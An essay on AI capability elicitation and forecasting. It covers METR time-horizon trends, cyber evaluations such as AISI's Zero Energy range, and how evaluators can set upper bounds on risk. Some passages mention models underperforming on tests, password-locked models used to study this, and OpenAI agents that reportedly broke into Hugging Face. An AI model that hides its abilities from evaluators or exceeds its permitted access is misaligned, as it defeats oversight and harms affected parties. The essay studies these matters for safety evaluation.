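Experiments on small models suggest that this kind of training mostly brings out existing ability in short runs and can add new ability in longer ones. The trend in capabilities may also help show whether reasoning models used up a stock of latent ability or opened a new source of progress. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 10 points a year, and a new method adds 5 points at once. The table shows how far the index would have risen two years later in four cases.

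| What the method did | Rise after two years |
|---|---|
| Used up progress that would have come anyway | 20 points |
| Used up progress, half of which would have come anyway | 22.5 points |
| Added 5 points and left later progress unchanged | 25 points |
| Added 5 points and made later progress two to three times as fast | 45 to 65 points |

Epoch AI's comparison of trends most closely resembles the last row. On the three measures that accelerated, the trend was best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. We would expect a jump like this if models had unused ability, while the steeper line suggests a new source of progress.

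Epoch AI could not tell which change was responsible, because developers were increasing reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well. The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check a model's answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare. WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The new source of progress may therefore be much weaker on work that developers cannot score automatically.

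Even a steeper trend could come from a stock of latent capabilities, if the stock is large and developers take several years to use it up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will probably slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. If that happens, reasoning models will look more like a temporary boost. If progress stays fast after developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than their other uses of compute, the case that reasoning models are a lasting new source of progress will be much stronger.

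### Has progress slowed since?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR page with results up to May 2026, reports no evidence that the exponential growth in time horizons is slowing. On the same page, METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. Its revised figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but only 131 days since 2023.

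The pace surprised people who follow these measurements closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already somewhat above the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would pass 24 hours around the middle of the year. The forecaster did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and had to guess how long people need for many of them.

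METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's suspicion that the fast trend is mainly in work that software can check.

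The trend seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. That uncertainty matters less for claw-back, which concerns the speed of progress. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

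Progress in ordinary work may be slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that models completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. This is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to real jobs, but it is weak evidence of claw-back, because a gap between tests and real work can exist without any slowdown. Finding a slowdown would require similar records from before reasoning models, and four months is too short to show a lasting change.

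AI systems now do part of the research, which could hide a slowdown caused by earlier gains. METR attributed most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to this use of AI. As thezvi recounts, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the detailed analysis before publication. The METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Part of the acceleration appears only in models Anthropic has not released, so outsiders who rely on public models could miss it.

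These results are evidence against the hope that getting more out of models would soon lead to a visible lull. ChatGPT and reasoning models both arrived before or during a period of rapid progress, and the people who watched most closely were still surprised in 2026. But the results do not refute claw-back, because Christiano's claim is about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that rising investment and automated research would have made progress three times as fast, but earlier elicitation had used up enough of the easy improvements that it was only twice as fast. Claw-back would then be large, even though observers would see only acceleration.

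Conjecture's argument has the same problem. Fast progress after ChatGPT does not show that ChatGPT caused it, since GPT-4 came out only 15 weeks later and investment was already rising. A slowdown in 2027 would not prove Christiano right either, because a shortage of chips or money could cause one.

To measure claw-back, researchers would need to know when AI would have reached the same level if the gap had stayed open. If ChatGPT brought public attention forward by 15 weeks, and a given level of AI then arrived 5 weeks earlier than it would have without ChatGPT, slower progress would have offset 10 of the 15 weeks, or two-thirds. Researchers can only guess when AI would have reached that level without ChatGPT, and Christiano's and Habryka's guesses differ by 4 to 15 weeks.

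## Does eliciting today's models help to predict the next ones?

Elicitation's value for forecasting is easier to check than claw-back, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened later. If intensive elicitation of today's model shows what the next one will do with little elicitation, evaluators get a warning, whether or not progress slows later.

A model may fail a task when given a simple prompt but succeed once in 100 attempts, or after some fine-tuning. The next model may be more reliable at every step and succeed on its first attempt. This would look like a sudden jump to evaluators who had tried only the simple prompt, but those who had also tried repeated attempts or fine-tuning would have expected it.

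Eliciting a current model's abilities gives warning of the next model's only if the elicitation and the next model's improvement overcome the same obstacle. A scaffold with a good memory can show what a model that keeps track of long tasks could do, but not what a model with knowledge the current one never learned could do. Fine-tuning can give warning even of an ability that isn't latent, because teaching a model something new can show how close it was to learning it.

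### Fine-tuning weak models to predict strong ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this idea to make a numerical forecast in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They studied tasks on which weaker models do no better than chance and stronger ones suddenly start to improve. A developer whose models all score at chance has no trend to extend, so they can't tell whether improvement will start with the next model or several models later.

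They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text during the first training run. A lower loss means a stronger model. They then described the score on a task as

$$\text{Perf} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which improvement starts, and $A$ is how steeply the score then rises. The score stays flat until $L$ falls below $E$.

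Fine-tuning on the task raises $E$, so the ability appears in weaker models, and more examples raise it further. Snell and colleagues modelled this shift as

$$E(D) = k (\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and the data determine $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$. Nobody can observe $E$ directly, so they fitted both equations together to the scores of many fine-tuned models. To predict when a model will succeed without fine-tuning, they extended the curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

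For example, suppose that $k = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.7$, with natural logarithms. The ability appears at a loss of 2.39 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and at 2.16 after fine-tuning on 100. For a prompt with five examples, the curve gives 1.86. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 would see the ability only after fine-tuning, but could predict that a five-example prompt will be enough once a later model reaches 1.86.

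Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with saved versions from many points in training. They fitted the curves to saved versions of the 3-billion-weight model, then checked the predictions against the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tasks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true one. The method also correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, which differed only in its training data, would start to improve earlier on MMLU.

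They then left out the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it predicted successfully from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability, and on GSM8K from models with 3.9 times less. The factor was only 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

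These factors translate roughly into months of warning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 4.3 gives about 19 months, and a factor of 1.9 gives about 8. The real warning would be shorter because better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less compute.

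This is good evidence that elicitation can predict some abilities, but the conditions were favourable. The models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and larger models had already solved all four tasks. Snell and colleagues also compared several formulas on the same tasks they used to test the method, so the method may do worse on a new task. In one harder case, they predicted that Llama 2 would start to solve the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

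A score is much easier to predict once it has started to rise. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted such scores for models with 1,000 times as much compute. They also suspect that fine-tuning on a single task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Many of the abilities that worry evaluators most require an agent to combine skills in this way.

### Two forecasts for the start of 2026

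Pimpale and colleagues used only public information to forecast the performance of agents. They fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models by release date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's benchmark score from its rating. On older data, this method was typically off by about 9.5 percentage points, although some tests looked only two months ahead.

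For two of their three benchmarks, they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold that limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

The third benchmark, RE-Bench, had only a low forecast. Its scores are on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert.

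| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Target score | Expected date, low | Expected date, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | none | 1 | December 2026 | none |

Measured as the time between the dates, the elicitation gap is 22 months on SWE-bench Verified and 6 months on Cybench. If we interpolate between the two points on the low SWE-bench curve, a simple scaffold would reach 62% in about May 2026. Someone who looked at the best scaffold in 2024 would therefore have seen that score more than a year before the forecast expected it from a simple one.

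SWE-bench Verified is a poor check on the forecast. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. So models could score high by remembering solutions, or stay below 90% because of faulty tests. The RE-Bench forecast is hard to disprove because its 95% interval for reaching the expert level runs from August 2025 to May 2033.

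Cybench gives a clearer result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had essentially saturated the benchmark. If saturation means a score of at least 90%, this happened eight months earlier than even the high forecast predicted, at the very start of that forecast's 95% interval. On a different set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's models had already improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

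Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious. Almost all of their data predated reasoning models, and they thought the two Cybench forecasts were close together because few people had tried hard to elicit better results. A small gap on a leaderboard can mean that better elicitation would add little, or just that nobody has tried it. A forecast that treats the best public result as the limit will miss any capabilities that have not yet been elicited.

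Benchmarks also saturate quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI relied partly on ExploitBench because it was new and scores still had room to rise. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. Forecasters can extend a benchmark trend to predict when models will reach the maximum score, but the benchmark can't show what models will be able to do after that.

### Which gains can anyone forecast?

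How hard it is to forecast an improvement depends on where it comes from. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for gains from inference compute, since these seem to follow regular scaling laws. For scaffolds and other systems, researchers can measure what past additions achieved, but this is a weaker guide to the next invention. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for its attacks. Extrapolating from past trends would not have predicted when somebody would do this or how well it would work.

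Forecasting is hardest for gains from restricted assets, such as classified data, and for the effects of many AI systems interacting across society. Goemans and colleagues also say that developers can't yet base much of their safety case on forecasts of any kind.

If inference gains are regular, an evaluator could save money by running a model with several small budgets and extending the resulting curve to a large one. AISI has released a tool called optstop that reduces the cost of each measurement by continuing to test where results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise or stable. The evaluator still has to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest budget tested.

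That assumption is reasonable for one model over a modest range, but much riskier when carried from one model to the next. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, large token budgets have made a large difference for models released since about November 2025. Testing only GPT-4o would not have revealed this, because it stopped improving well before 10 million tokens.

The token budget also affects forecasts of the overall trend. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, said that the length of some hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, which would be a 2.8-fold increase in a year. At AISI's doubling times from July 2026, the yearly increase would be about 25-fold with a small budget and 280-fold with a large one. These two rates may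 not last a full year, but a forecast based on the small budget could soon be far too low.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

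Seven months is within the range of AISI's estimates for the gap between small and large token budgets, so more effort on earlier models might have revealed some of the same ability. For a rough check using The Last Ones, 4o4 AI's *Import AI 450* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in AISI's later comparison, with 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

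A tenfold increase in tokens therefore gave Opus 4.6 another 6.2 steps. If it kept improving at that rate, it would match Mythos Preview's 22 steps with

$$10^{8} \times 10^{6/6.2} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{8}$$

tokens, or nearly a billion. To average all 32 steps, it would need about 38 billion. These figures are probably too low, because a model that cannot get past a particular step gains nothing from more tokens. An evaluator with ten times the budget might therefore have seen Mythos Preview's average progress coming, but would probably not have seen a complete attack.

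Mythos Preview did complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved, in 3 of 10, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in exploitation. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let an attacker run any code they chose, while Mythos Preview often could. But earlier models did sometimes succeed, so they may have been under-elicited, especially since software can check which of many attempted exploits work. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index count only a single attempt, so they can't distinguish an ability that was rare in earlier models from one that was absent.

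The evidence on finding flaws more strongly suggests that earlier models had unused ability. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. The security start-up AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is suggestive, although recognising a flaw is easier once somebody has found it.

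The curl project is a more natural comparison. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on their code before Mythos Preview was available, and the new model then found just one minor flaw. We would expect this if earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find. However, curl is among the most heavily audited software in the world, so there may have been few flaws left for any model to find. Mythos Preview did judge the seriousness of flaws better and raise fewer false alarms, which saves people a lot of checking.

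Some of the new ability probably came from the training run itself. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes Mythos as the first of a group of models trained on a new generation of chips. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos fits the earlier trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, and that the real change was that developers could once again build larger models. If so, a forecaster would have learned more from Anthropic's training plans than from further tests of Opus 4.6.

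Under-use of earlier models probably explains much of the rise in discovered flaws and perhaps some of the improvement in exploitation. The complete network attacks look mostly new, but there was some warning of them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, a notable jump itself.

### GPT-6 Astra and Zero Energy

The second jump surprised the professional evaluators at AISI. They spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

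Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. AISI had kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

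Part of the surprise came from a mistake in the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI's prediction was therefore about a harder test than the one the models took. The network also had no human defenders, and one of Windows' main security features was switched off. These weaknesses make the result less alarming, but if Sol faced the same network, they don't explain why it failed and both Astra models succeeded.

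OpenAI had reason to be less surprised than AISI. In August 2026, OpenAI said Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which is above the "High" level it had assigned to Sol. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Sol already had many of the necessary skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol averaged 94% on short network attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The two models were almost equal at avoiding detection, with scores of 51% and 52%.

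Small differences between models on short tasks can become large on a long one. If an attack needed ten independent steps and Sol completed each 85% of the time, it would finish about 20% of its attempts, while a model that never failed a step would finish all of them. An evaluator using this calculation would have expected Sol to succeed occasionally on Zero Energy. Since Sol never succeeded, the network probably also required something that the short tasks did not test.

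AISI's description of the runs is the best evidence that much of the jump was new ability. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, but those ranges contained planted routes and may never have given a model a reason to do its own research.

Sol might have succeeded with more elicitation effort. AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve results on the range, and this applies to Sol too. Further training could also help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of Sol, was better than Sol at finding new flaws and judging their severity. If that version could solve Zero Energy, elicitation would have given a warning before Astra arrived.

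The two Astra models show how a higher spending limit can give early warning of a capability. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With a limit of $200 a run, an evaluator would have seen GPT-6 Astra fail at least half the time, then a jump in the success rate with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the limit had been high enough for GPT-6 Astra to finish, the evaluator would have seen only a fall in cost between the two models.

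The cost fell by a factor of about 2.6 between those two models. If it had fallen by the same factor between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Sol would have needed about $1,100 a run. The drop from Sol to Astra was probably larger, but even several thousand dollars is a small expense for a government evaluator. If Sol succeeded at that price, AISI could have had its warning before Astra's release. If Sol kept failing, the case that Astra's ability was new would be much stronger.

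## Can evaluators find hidden capability without speeding up progress?

More expensive tests of Sol might have warned AISI about Astra. But the scaffolds, prompts and training that make a test thorough can also make a model more useful, so an evaluator who searches hard for hidden ability may help developers. In the debate on Gabriel Alfour's 2025 essay, one participant put this dilemma to METR and to AI Village, a public project in which AI agents use computers: evaluators who elicit weakly miss the abilities that matter and make people feel safer than they should, but those who elicit well and publish are doing competitive capability work.

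Another participant replied that evaluators add too little for this to matter. METR had worked hard to raise scores on its own tasks and had beaten many commercial scaffolds of the time. But it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a command line, compared with 74% in a fuller setup.

This is a good reply for coding, where developers have already tried most of what an evaluator would think of, so the evaluator misses little and reveals little that developers don't already know. It works less well for abilities that developers neglect. Greenblatt, for example, finds it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful to people who want biological weapons. A weak test could miss a lot of that ability, and a published method would help attackers even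 if it did little for AI companies.

Greenblatt also suggested a way to estimate hidden ability without eliciting it. An evaluator measures performance on the kinds of task that developers have trained models on heavily, then assumes that better elicitation would bring performance on messier work up to the same level. If a model completes 12-hour coding tasks but can't run a shop for an hour, the evaluator assumes it could run one for 12 hours. This method doesn't produce a better model. Someone objected that a rough bound is not enough for high assurance, because evaluators don't know what they are missing and the gap could grow gradually without obvious signs. The method would also underestimate a model that was better at some neglected skill than at coding.

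Evaluators can also elicit a model's capabilities as thoroughly as they can and keep their methods private. This avoids most of the speedup in AI progress, but it is worth doing only if thorough elicitation can show that a model is safe enough to release.

### When does a failed test set an upper bound?

Many safety policies assume that evaluators can find hidden capability. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies signed commitments to manage the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, points out that policies of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" depend on accurate evaluations, and argues that evaluations are not on track to be good enough. Developers also justify releasing their models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes.

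Barnett and Thiergart argued that tests can set only a lower bound on what a system can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets a narrower goal, an upper bound on the harm that particular models will do in a particular setting. An evaluator then needs to rule out only what the people in that setting could achieve. Redwood divides the work into four steps.

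The table applies them to an invented case. A developer wants to know whether its model would let lone attackers take over a hospital's computer network.

| Step | In this case | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a risk metric | The chance that any lone attacker succeeds within a year | The metric covers the harm that matters |
| Build a proxy task | A simulated hospital network with weaker defences than a real one | Anyone who could take over the real network could also take over the simulated one |
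| Elicit | 100 full-time contractors attack it with the model's help | The contractors are at least as capable as the attackers, and the model does as well for them as it would in real use |
| Extrapolate | Turn the contractors' results into a bound on real attacks | There are enough attempts, and conditions stay the same |

Suppose that each contractor makes one independent attempt and all 100 fail. The highest success rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$, or about 3%. If 20 lone attackers then make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as

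$$1 - 0.05^{20/100} \approx 45\%.$$

A hundred failures by themselves leave almost even odds of a successful attack. The developer would need about 6,000 failures to bring the bound down to 1%.

The developer could lower the bound with less effort by showing that a real attack is harder than the simulated one. If only one in ten attackers who could beat the simulation would also get past a hospital's security staff, the bound falls to about 6%. The developer would need separate evidence for the one-in-ten figure.

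Redwood compares labour and skill instead of counting attempts. A team of 100 contractors is probably larger than all the likely lone attackers combined, and probably more skilled. If the contractors pool what they learn and still find no way in, a lone attacker is unlikely to find one. This reasoning justifies more confidence than the statistics alone, but it would fail against a government that can employ more and better hackers than the developer.

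Evaluators have to extrapolate less when a proxy task is more realistic. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps from an attack, some with a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps. However, novices may not know how to use a model well, so the result is weak evidence of what skilled attackers could do with one.

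The hardest assumption to check is that the model does as well in the test as it would in use. A developer can fine-tune the model on similar tasks, but this corrects underperformance only if the model underperforms on the training tasks in the same way as on the test, the training penalises that underperformance, and the model then improves. Human demonstrations may not be good enough for this training. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training a model to copy people could make it perform worse.

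Developers can test their elicitation methods on password-locked models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. But Redwood notes that this only shows whether training recovers performance somebody has already seen, and a real model might have abilities above that level.

A test also has to be hard enough for the model to fail. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Evaluators could try problems that nobody has solved, but these may not stay unsolved for long. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that a recent model began to produce "groundbreaking results" on open problems in mathematics.

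OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows what a developer can do when it has no upper bound on a model's capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". OpenAI had treated the ability as possible for three and a half weeks before it was confident that Astra had it, time that a company waiting for a positive result would have lost.

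### How hard should a developer try?

Since no one can try everything, a safety policy needs some point at which testing may stop. OpenAI's testers try to reach the point where they have gotten as much out of a model as someone planning severe harm could. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mainly covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the company regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, and combines cheap, frequent tests with occasional rigorous ones.

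The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, already acknowledged that fine-tuning and tailored prompts might bring out more ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began another revision in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and Astra had come close to the critical threshold.

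Evaluators have a finite task if they only need to match what an attacker could elicit, but attackers have more time than they do. A stricter standard would require evaluators to estimate what someone with a given budget could elicit within, say, a year of release. That estimate would have to account for methods nobody has invented yet, and forecasts of new scaffolds are still weak.

Another approach is to set the limit well below the dangerous level. Redwood accepts imperfect elicitation if the safety margin is large enough. AISI's sevenfold gap between small and large token budgets suggests how large the margin might have to be. If a developer considers a 20-hour horizon on hacking tasks dangerous but tests with the small budget, it should act when it measures about 3 hours. Allowing for future scaffolds would require a larger margin.

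Evaluators who keep adding compute until the score stops rising may not reach that point before the test ends. Scores stopped rising early on HealthBench, but every model's score was still rising when AISI's capture-the-flag tests ended. A flat curve also shows only that more compute no longer helps with one method. A new scaffold can still raise the score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

All these standards work better if the developer tests again after release. Redwood proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions stay roughly fixed, and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. A team standing in for lone attackers can keep up without outdoing every AI researcher in the world, because it reads the same published research as the attackers.

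Retesting helps much less once a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall them. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, it is reasonable to test often, with methods as strong as those attackers have today. Before releasing weights, a developer should allow for several years of improvements by other people, but current forecasts are not good enough to estimate how much those improvements will add to the model's capabilities.

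Outside evaluators can apply these standards only if developers give them enough access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about Anthropic's 2024 model, infers that AISI had only shallow access to the model, while Anthropic did not share its techniques for getting past refusals. The post warns that users with more time and later methods could find capabilities that such an evaluator had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

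### What should evaluators publish?

When ARC Evals, now METR, first described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts, the details of its agents and any detailed discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Readers learned roughly what the models could do without getting instructions for building better agents. Christiano, who argued for sharing more than test scores, wanted the team to eventually become considerably more open.

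Results published without methods are hard to check, because readers can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the test was too poor to find it. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing the token budget, the hours of expert work and the kinds of method used, while keeping the prompts, code and training data private. Readers could then judge how much effort went into the test without being able to copy it.

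Secrecy kept the public from checking some of the most important evidence in METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledging that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to thezvi, METR said that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. By contrast, OpenAI published data on its training progress that November. OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

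Evaluators could also publish a single score for a group of models, so that governments could follow the field without companies getting a ranking to compete over. That score should be the highest in the group, because an average can hide a dangerous model. If four models score 20% on a test of dangerous ability and a fifth scores 90%, the average is only 34%. Even with the highest score, the public wouldn't know which model needed stronger safeguards.

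Private reports to governments can include results and the methods officials would need to test other models. But outsiders can't judge whether the government responded well.

Restricting a model's release is a different kind of precaution because it limits who can use an ability that people already know about. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as unreleased, although Anthropic had publicly announced what it could do. Restriction gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't stop competitors from learning that the ability is possible, as DeepSeek did from o1.

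Evaluators can best decide whether to withhold a method by estimating how soon others would try it anyway. If several groups are likely to find a prompt within a month, keeping it secret delays them by at most a month and prevents anyone else from checking the result. Christiano notes that several people independently developed tools like AutoGPT before such tools worked well. A training recipe for a dangerous ability that companies have no reason to develop could stay unknown for much longer, so an evaluator has good reason to keep it private.

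Benchmarks raise a similar problem, because a good test shows developers what to improve. Open Philanthropy surveyed researchers about this risk in 2023, when it was preparing to fund new tests of language model agents. Christiano believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing information about capabilities, and said he would become more doubtful if he learned that most opposed it. A survey can show whether a funder is acting against its field's judgement, but not how much a benchmark would speed up progress.

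In the discussion of the survey, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned the benefits of evaluations more than their downsides. He thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once tests revealed dangerous capabilities. He would have preferred work on hard limits straight away. Evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way. Oliver Habryka was more confident than others that slowing AI down was good, and was not convinced that present-day humanity is better placed to handle very advanced AI.

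Soares's objection matters because a measurement that changes nobody's behaviour has no safety benefit to offset the acceleration. There is now some evidence that measurements change behaviour. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the tests of Astra, and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the first training run of its next model by six weeks in November 2026, citing concern about AI systems improving themselves. Both steps are much weaker than the hard limits Soares wanted.

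### What if measured capability sets the pace?

The results of elicitation would matter much more if developers agreed to slow down at certain levels of capability. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says a limit based on loss would ignore reinforcement learning.

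Kaplan supported this with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The numbers below come from Faisal and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

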